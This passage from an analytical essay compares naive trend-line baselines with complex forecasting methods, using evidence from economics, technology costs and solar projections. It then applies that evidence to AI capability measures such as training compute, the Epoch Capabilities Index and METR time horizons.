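| Half the estimated trend | 0.25 | 0.56 | 9 | 9.81 |

The no-change forecast requires no estimate, but it is 1 too low on average, which adds 1 to its expected squared error. The average of four past changes is right on average, but its variance adds 9/4. With 20 past changes the variance would fall to 0.45, and the analyst with the right model would forecast more accurately.

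The break-even point here is nine changes. In general, if the trend is μ a year and the shocks have standard deviation σ, an estimated trend beats a no-change forecast on average only if it is estimated from more than (σ/μ)² past changes. This threshold is the same however far ahead the forecast is, because the no-change forecast's bias and the trend's estimation error both grow in proportion to the time ahead.

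Halving the estimated trend does best in this example, although it is also a wrong model. Forecasters often reduce a trend this way and call it damping. The same arithmetic applies to more elaborate models, because each extra number to estimate adds variance and improves the forecast only if it removes more bias than the variance it adds.

### When the level shifts

So far we have assumed that the future works like the past. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied what happens when it doesn't, and found that serious forecast failures come mainly from location shifts, which are changes in the average level around which a quantity moves. They found that a wrong model alone rarely causes such failures. If a model leaves out something important but the economy stays stable, its forecasts will be about as accurate as its fit to past data suggested.

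For example, suppose that unemployment averages 5% and moves halfway back to that average each year. An economist's model uses this rule and the 5% average. Then the average moves to 8%. Leaving out random shocks, unemployment goes from 5% to 6.5%, 7.25% and 7.63% over the next three years. The model still assumes an average of 5%, so it predicts 5%, 5.75% and 6.13%. Its forecasts will be 1.5 points too low every year until someone updates the average. The no-change forecast uses the latest value as its prediction, so its errors shrink from 1.5 points to 0.75 and then 0.38.

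The no-change rule is less accurate when the level is stable. In this example, its expected squared error would then be a third larger than the model's. Which is more accurate over a few decades therefore depends on how often the level shifts and by how much. Economists can also get some of the rule's protection by adding a model's latest error to its next forecast. That would have corrected the model completely from the second year on, but in stable periods it adds last year's random shock to this year's forecast.

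A trend forecast that starts from the latest value recovers from a shift in level just as quickly, but it adapts more slowly to a change in the growth rate. If the forecaster averages the last six yearly changes, half of them still reflect the old rate three years after the growth rate shifts.

### The evidence for simplicity

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, looked for conditions under which complexity makes forecasts more accurate. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and the simple method was better or about as good in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave usable figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. One of the studies tested seven extrapolation methods on 15 weekly economic indicators. Forecasting no change was the most accurate method on average, with half the error of the most complex one.

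However, Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. They count an election forecast as simple even though it used 27 variables, which came from nine published models and were weighted equally. Its error was 48% lower than the typical model's. This fits the arithmetic above, since equal weights don't have to be estimated, but a forecast with 27 variables is hardly a naive baseline. The 97 comparisons are therefore evidence for transparent methods in general more than for the no-change rule.

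The figures are also rough. Green and Armstrong rated the methods themselves, counted ties in favour of simplicity and called their assessments "crude". One team disagreed with their reading of its results on neural networks. Green and Armstrong asked other researchers for contrary evidence but set aside most of the studies they received, typically because these had equated complexity with the number of variables. They were also writing before the M5 competition, which machine learning clearly won.

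Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) wrote *Is there a golden rule?* in reply to a companion paper that proposed "be conservative" as the golden rule of forecasting. They accept its main ideas for the average situation but warn against applying the rule automatically, because no single extrapolation method suits every problem. Their *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, published the same year, covers how to choose a method for each series. Green and Armstrong accept that its findings support giving some methods more weight when there is prior evidence about which work best.

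Green and Armstrong blame incentives for the continued use of complex forecasting methods when simple ones do so well. Researchers advance by publishing in journals that favour complexity. In one experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the abstracts of two papers and gave a higher rating to the one containing a meaningless sentence with an equation. Complexity can also suit clients and consultants, since it is fairly easy to build a complex model that supports a client's plans. Armstrong once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had bought an expensive model of how advertising affected its market share. None of them could explain how it worked, even though the vendor had run courses on it. A method's popularity is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy, though none of this proves that a particular complex model is inaccurate.

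### The error band of a trend line

Technology is the closest comparison for AI, because forecasters usually have only a short record of something that keeps improving. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be in that situation. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

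log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

If costs behave this way, the logarithmic trend forecast can miss for two reasons. One is that future shocks accumulate. If each has variance σ², then after t years they add up to tσ². The other is that the forecaster doesn't know the true average change. An estimate from m past yearly changes has variance σ²/m, and an error in the yearly rate counts t times over after t years, which contributes t²σ²/m. Together:

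error variance ≈ σ² × (t + t²/m)

With six past changes and a forecast three years ahead, the factor is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5. The typical error is σ times the square root of that, or about 2.1σ. For solar panels, σ is about 0.15 in natural log units, so a three-year forecast would be within a factor of about 1.4 of the actual cost two-thirds of the time, and within about 1.9 in 95% of cases.

The table gives the typical error for other cases, in multiples of σ.

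| Past yearly changes | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast of next year. For a forecast ten years ahead, having only six past changes makes the typical error over 60% larger than it would be if the trend were known exactly. When the number of years ahead (t) is greater than the number of past changes (m), more of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend than from future shocks.

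More frequent measurements don't solve this problem, because the extra points cancel out of the trend estimate. Monthly data for the same six years would give 72 changes instead of six, but the formula would still produce 4.5σ², where σ is the yearly figure.

They do help to estimate σ, which the forecaster doesn't know either. Farmer and Lafond show that this uncertainty multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For six changes (m = 6), the typical error rises from 2.1 to 2.7 times the estimated σ. For three changes, the expected squared error is infinite, so a forecaster with a record that short has to get σ from another source, such as data on similar technologies.

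Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, milk and beer. At each point in the past, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are not independent, since years of unusually fast progress tend to come together.

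When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon. For a forecast three years ahead based on six past changes, the correction raises the factor from 4.5 to about 7 and the typical error to about 2.6σ. They chose the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, so the match is not a fully independent test, but one value fitted 20 horizons at once. Errors also kept falling as they used longer records, up to 16 changes, which suggests that the older data were still useful. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend forecast.

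We can combine their estimates with the break-even rule above to see how many past annual changes a trend forecast should need to beat a forecast of no change. Solar panel costs fell by about 10% a year with a σ of 0.15, so three changes are enough. For transistors, one is enough. The cost of aluminium fell by only about 2% a year with a σ of 0.08, so a forecaster would need more than about 16.

### Rival laws of progress

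Some researchers expected to do better than a plain trend by explaining why costs fall. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, because manufacturers learn by doing. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies.

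Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. The most elaborate models did badly. One that combined the two laws fit past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Another that combined cumulative and annual production did relatively poorly at long horizons. Nagy and colleagues attribute both failures to overfitting, where a model with more numbers to estimate fits the quirks of past data.

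The two leading laws, Wright's and Moore's, perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as in Wright's law, and that production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 20% every three years, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts does little to reduce the error.

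Wright's law also had an advantage in the backtest that it wouldn't have in practice. It predicts cost from production, and Nagy and colleagues used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict first. A baseline should need as little knowledge as possible, so the plain trend in time is the better choice.

Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, so which technology someone is forecasting matters more than which law they use. This may not hold for very young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* examined electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and found that equally defensible versions of Wright's law gave very different projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

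### Trend lines against experts

The best direct comparison of trend lines with expert judgement comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tests both against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The experts had given probability ranges for future costs, and the trend forecasts applied versions of Wright's and Moore's laws to the data available at various past dates.

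The trend models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre that took part. The models' ranges, which were meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, also did so much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally too narrow.

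Both approaches underestimated progress, with central cost forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets. If the same subsidies and investment boom pushed down the cost of several technologies at once, the comparison amounts to fewer than six independent tests. The forecasts also covered ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

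The experts' errors were not unusual. The follow-up *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* found that wind power specialists surveyed in 2015 had also greatly underestimated how far costs would fall over the next five years. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast. Experts therefore have a reason to keep their forecasts unremarkable, besides any incentive from journals to use complicated methods.

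Experts may be more useful if they are asked to describe a technology rather than forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised. They then used the answers to choose a base rate of cost decline from the records of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

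### Solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes widely used projections of how much solar power the world will install, based on a large simulation of energy markets that it has developed over more than 20 years. Yet these projections looked much like no-change forecasts. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out that the agency's main scenario repeatedly held annual installations roughly constant. Each year installations rose, and the next edition started from the new figure and projected roughly flat installations again.

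In 2018 the IEA's projection for annual solar additions was even lower than a no-change forecast. The world added a record 97 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2017, but pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the IEA's main scenario had annual additions declining to 90 GW by 2035.

The IEA considered and rejected a plain exponential in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* It calculated that the recent growth rate of 27% a year would take annual solar additions past 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, which it considered far beyond what governments had planned. It also pointed to onshore wind, where annual additions dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs had kept falling.

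At 27% growth a year, annual solar additions would have reached 517 GW in 2024. The actual figure was 593 GW, according to a pv magazine column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland. The exponential forecast was 13% too low, while the no-change forecast of 97 GW was 84% too low. In 2020, however, the exponential forecast was the less accurate of the two. Growth had stalled in 2018, when additions fell in China, and the world added only about 140 GW in 2020. The exponential forecast for that year was about 60 GW too high, and the no-change forecast was about 43 GW too low.

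The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, because they work out what would follow from given policies. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complains that this defence can explain away any error. The defence is reasonable for a single scenario, since governments did strengthen their policies, but it is weaker for a long series of misses in the same direction, particularly as many readers use the scenarios as forecasts. Lopez and colleagues reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the problem was concentrated in fast-growing technologies.

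Hostility to solar power can't be the whole explanation either, because even Greenpeace's projections were too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. The agency has since raised its expectations several times (Carbon Brief, *‘Exceptional new normal’*, 2021), but many published cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

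A different exponential forecast for solar power failed badly. Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's past growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The forecast was based on years when solar power was tiny and growing much faster than 27% a year. Even for solar power, the best-known success of trend extrapolation, the result depended on which years the trend was fitted to.

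### When trend lines failed

Some trends end at a physical limit. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. At that rate they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2014, but they reached only about 4 because faster chips produced more heat than anyone could cheaply remove. The 14 years of data showed no sign of this slowdown, and the formula for the error band would have given it almost no probability. Engineers who understood the heat problem could have predicted it, and a forecast that uses such knowledge can beat a trend line.

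The limit on coal power is easier to calculate. Farmer and Lafond note that typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even an improvement to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed, while solar panels halve in cost about every seven and a half years. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, so the no-change forecast is the sensible baseline for coal.

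A change in the price of an input can also interrupt a trend. Solar panels stopped getting cheaper for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, expected this to be temporary, and it was. Panel prices rose in early 2021, when the price of polysilicon soared. These interruptions did not end the trend, but they would have made a forecast for the next two or three years badly wrong.

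Some technologies never had a falling cost trend to extend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled over the decades Farmer and Lafond examined. Expert forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for much of that time, so a trend line would probably have been a useful check on them too.

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, from their backtest because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen. They were interested in technologies that improve, but they applied this test to each technology's full record, including the later years that the backtest treated as unknown. A forecaster halfway through those records couldn't have made the same selection. Nagy and colleagues likewise required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excludes technologies that companies abandoned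 early.

The published error bands are therefore probably too narrow for a technology that may or may not keep improving. Farmer and Lafond found that their results hardly changed when they removed a random half of the technologies, but this doesn't rule out selection bias, because the remaining technologies had also all kept improving.

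## Which straight line should AI capability forecasts be compared with?

The main measures that a trend forecast for AI could extend are training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Compute and time horizons have risen in fairly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the index on a linear scale. But the lines lead to different forecasts, and each can change a great deal depending on which years are used to fit it.

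### From training compute to capability

Compute has the longest record. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Extending that growth gives a forecast of compute, but getting from there to a forecast of AI capabilities takes several more steps.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so forecasters usually multiply two kinds of growth:

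effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute then grows 27-fold. Using a 2024 estimate of about threefold instead, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year. After three years, the two projections of effective compute differ by a factor of eight, which is more than seven months of growth even at the faster rate.

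The forecaster then has to estimate the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Finally, the forecaster converts the loss into a benchmark score using an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models.

Changes in how companies train models have made this last step much less reliable. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining. It then attempts problems in reinforcement learning, and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

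A Japanese summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the index's recent pace. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest score. A forecaster also cannot draw one loss line for the whole industry, because each company measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable.

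Training compute has also become a poor guide to which models are best. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25. If training compute had grown 4.5 times a year from there, it would have reached nearly 2 × 10^27 by March 2026, at least 18 times what most of the new Claude models used. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the largest of these models may have used more than 10^26.

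A better estimate of efficiency would not fully solve the problem, because there may be no single number to estimate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his hypothetical example, a new model design saves almost no compute in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. The multiplier in the formula above therefore changes with the amount of compute used in training.

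The compute line is a reasonable baseline for forecasts of compute, although companies rarely publish the figures. Using it to forecast capability requires at least three estimated conversions, which makes it too elaborate to count as a naive baseline.

### The index line

Extending a measure of capability directly avoids these conversions. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

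score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Although the equation doesn't include dates or compute, the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the published index.

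Ho and colleagues extended this line as a "naive extrapolation", which adds 1.65 units by October 2028, about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, but the interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks. As with compute, converting the units adds error, so the index line works best as a baseline for forecasts of the index.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above the trend.

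We can check how different lines would have done over the preceding year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, a score of 154. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, so a no-change forecast would have been 20 points too low. A line rising 14 points a year from 154 would have reached 168, 6 points too low, although that slope partly reflects models released in 2026. Someone in November 2025 could have drawn a line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, to Gemini 3 Pro. That line rises 17 points a year and would have reached 171, 3 points too low.

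A line based on an older window would have done much worse. Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate had increased by 90% in April 2024, so the earlier pace was about 7 points a year. A line at that pace would have reached 161, missing by 13 points.

A forecast error of 3 points is hard to interpret because Epoch AI keeps refitting the scale. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in one article and at 169 in the November comparison with Fable 5.2.

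The line also depends on which companies' models it includes. A late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, separates the index by company. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and the company then overtook OpenAI. On this account, the frontier line joins one company's acceleration to another's, and a forecaster who sees two successive accelerations in it might wrongly expect a third.

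Even the later break is disputable. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes an Anthropic analysis that fitted a single line to eight of the company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That line rises 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index, and the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, scored only 1 point above it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shortly before Opus 4.7, was a bigger jump.

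### How fast does the time horizon double?

METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about four months for the most recent models. On the longer task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time for the whole record was about 196 days, or 6.4 months. For models released since 2023, the change of suite cut the estimate from 165 days to 131. Faisal reported an even shorter doubling time, 3.6 months, from the November 2026 update.

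These estimates are fairly far apart, and the differences compound. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein. The table starts from five hours on that date and extends each pace to the end of 2026, just over 13 months later.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
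|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019–2025 | 18 hours |
| 196 days | METR, whole record, new tasks | 21 hours |
| 165 days | METR, since 2023, old tasks | 27 hours |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023, new tasks | 42 hours |
| 4 months | METR, 2024 and early 2025 | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, November 2026 | 64 hours |

The highest forecast is about three and a half times the lowest. A forecaster who predicted 35 hours could therefore present the baseline as much too low or much too high. A baseline that used the 3.6-month pace would also include information from after the forecast date.

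Estimated doubling times already varied with the period measured in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Very short periods produce much more extreme lines. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the jump in capability with Mythos Preview and considers what would happen if the time horizon doubled every month. From an estimated 87 hours, seven more doublings in 2026 would give 11,136 hours, or over five years of full-time work. The author doesn't think this is likely.

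So far, the evidence favours the faster lines. In May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is almost what the seven-month line forecast for December. Faisal's report put the best models at about a working week in November, which is close to 40 hours. A four-month doubling time would have given 40 hours by then, and a seven-month doubling time would have given 16. But the November update used new tasks, so this comparison is only approximate.

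Changing how the analysis handles data from METR's human testers affects the doubling time much less than changing the window does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, so a forecast of the growth rate can be sound even if the horizon estimates are wrong. However, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. That bias would affect the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

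METR's line also applies only to METR's kind of task. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Part of that gap must come from comparing different tasks, so it does not show that the line is wrong about METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast within METR's November update. Growth was still exponential where a computer could check the answer, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Forecasts of AI's performance in real work therefore need a baseline drawn from records of real work.

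### Epoch AI's backtest

The best evidence on which line to use is a backtest in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend if the data justified it. The other five accelerate. From slowest to fastest, they are a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time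 horizon, so a straight line for that measure means that the time horizon grows exponentially.

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding windows. For the index, it first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later models. It then added one observation, refitted every curve and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. The starting points for the other measures were January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated errors over several horizons but decided in advance to treat six months as the main one.

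The pair of lines did best on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single line did best.

Epoch AI also tested how sensitive the rankings were to the choice of data. It prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or counting all the main numbered releases from three companies. For each version, it removed single observations or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would rank first. The overall conclusions held in all four versions, but several accelerating curves also did well on each of the three accelerating measures. The backtest therefore shows clearly that progress sped up, but much less clearly what shape growth has taken since.

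The three wins for the pair of lines are not independent. All three measures rate many of the same models and concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because they can check answers automatically. The wins may all reflect one event, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect because there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

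Hindsight is a more serious problem. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that separating reasoning models would be useful. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and one in early 2025 would have had to decide from very few of them whether a new trend had begun. The line that could bend is the fairer comparison because its bend was fitted to the data in each window, but it did not perform best overall on those three measures. The split is now public knowledge, so a baseline for new forecasts can use it as long as everyone agrees which models count as reasoning models.

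### The sigmoid dispute

None of Epoch AI's eight curves was designed to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that such a curve fits METR's data just as well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

horizon = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The best fit put t₀ at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

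METR had already considered this type of sigmoid, the logistic curve. Its page on time horizons says that the curve is a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that small differences in early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. This happens because, long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly K × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(rt), which stays the same if we double K and move t₀ later by one doubling time. The early data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of ten hours from one of twenty, or of a thousand.

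Ge and colleagues answer that the data are no longer early. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they calculated both errors on the data used for fitting, and they fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a four-minute horizon by half adds only 4. The sigmoid's advantage therefore comes mostly from the last few models, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

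Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR's horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve typically missed by only about five minutes, so its ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. METR published the model's result of nearly five hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper did not include it. The fitted sigmoid then failed as a forecast within weeks. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra notes that this estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

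But Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the case for continued exponential growth was, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they call such growth plausible. They also proposed a second model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning ability. They prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as each one passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. On this view, anyone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is implicitly predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the old ones.

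They estimated that the inflection in reasoning ability would come in June 2026. METR's November update still showed exponential growth, which counts somewhat against that date, but five months of noisy measurements is a short test. The general argument could be right even though this curve failed. A sigmoid is hard to use as a naive baseline on a scale with no upper limit, because it requires an estimate of the ceiling, and the data provide almost no information about the ceiling until growth has clearly slowed. A straight line avoids this estimate, but it will be badly wrong if growth slows. A sigmoid makes more sense for a benchmark score that stops at 100%, because the ceiling is known.

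### Are equal steps equally hard?

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon treats every doubling of the horizon as equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) tests a closely related assumption in METR's method. To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. The paper instead estimates the shape of that relationship from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

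They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that can do tasks of a few minutes therefore needs only a little more ability to do many half-hour tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

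They checked their version by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families, fitting the statistical models to the rest and predicting success on the omitted tasks. Their estimates were more accurate than METR-style models' on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date mainly from the GPT-4 era. Results for individual AI models were usually too noisy to show which method was more accurate.

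Surprisingly, this does little to undermine METR's trend line. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's underlying ability, without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled those abilities to fit METR's chart, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Their straight-line trend is also a real pattern in the data, because neither method uses release dates to estimate a model's horizon.

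The bigger concern is extending the line into the future. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed run up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty is flat between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a small gain in ability could increase the horizon tenfold. If difficulty rises unusually steeply there, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. Most of the forecasts in the doubling-time table are near or beyond the 30-hour limit of the analysed tasks. A trend forecast in hours therefore assumes both that ability will keep growing at its past pace and that difficulty will keep rising with task length as it has so far.

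### A rule fixed in advance

A baseline is usable only if all these choices are made before anyone knows the outcome. For the time horizon, a rule written in late November 2025 could have been to take all public models that set a record for METR's 50% horizon in the previous two years, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and project forward from the latest record at that line's slope to the target date. For the index, the same rule would use the scores instead of their logarithms.

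The two-year window is a compromise. Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs found that longer records usually gave better forecasts, but Epoch AI's backtest found that a line fitted before reasoning models arrived was soon too low. A moving window drops old data automatically, so nobody has to decide whether a new era has begun, but the line adapts slowly to a sudden change in pace. Another option is to average a long-term line with a recent one, and averaging the logarithms of the 18-hour and 49-hour forecasts gives about 30 hours. Either method would work as a baseline, as long as the forecaster doesn't switch between them afterwards.

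The starting date also matters. A five-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 18 hours by the end of 2026 if the line starts at the release of Opus 4.5, but 16 if it starts on 1 January. Starting from the latest record also carries any error in that measurement into the forecast. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours instead of 12, every later value on a line drawn from it would be double what it should be. When measurements are this noisy, it may be better to start from the fitted line's value on that date, which averages the errors of several models, but the forecast then responds more slowly to a real jump.

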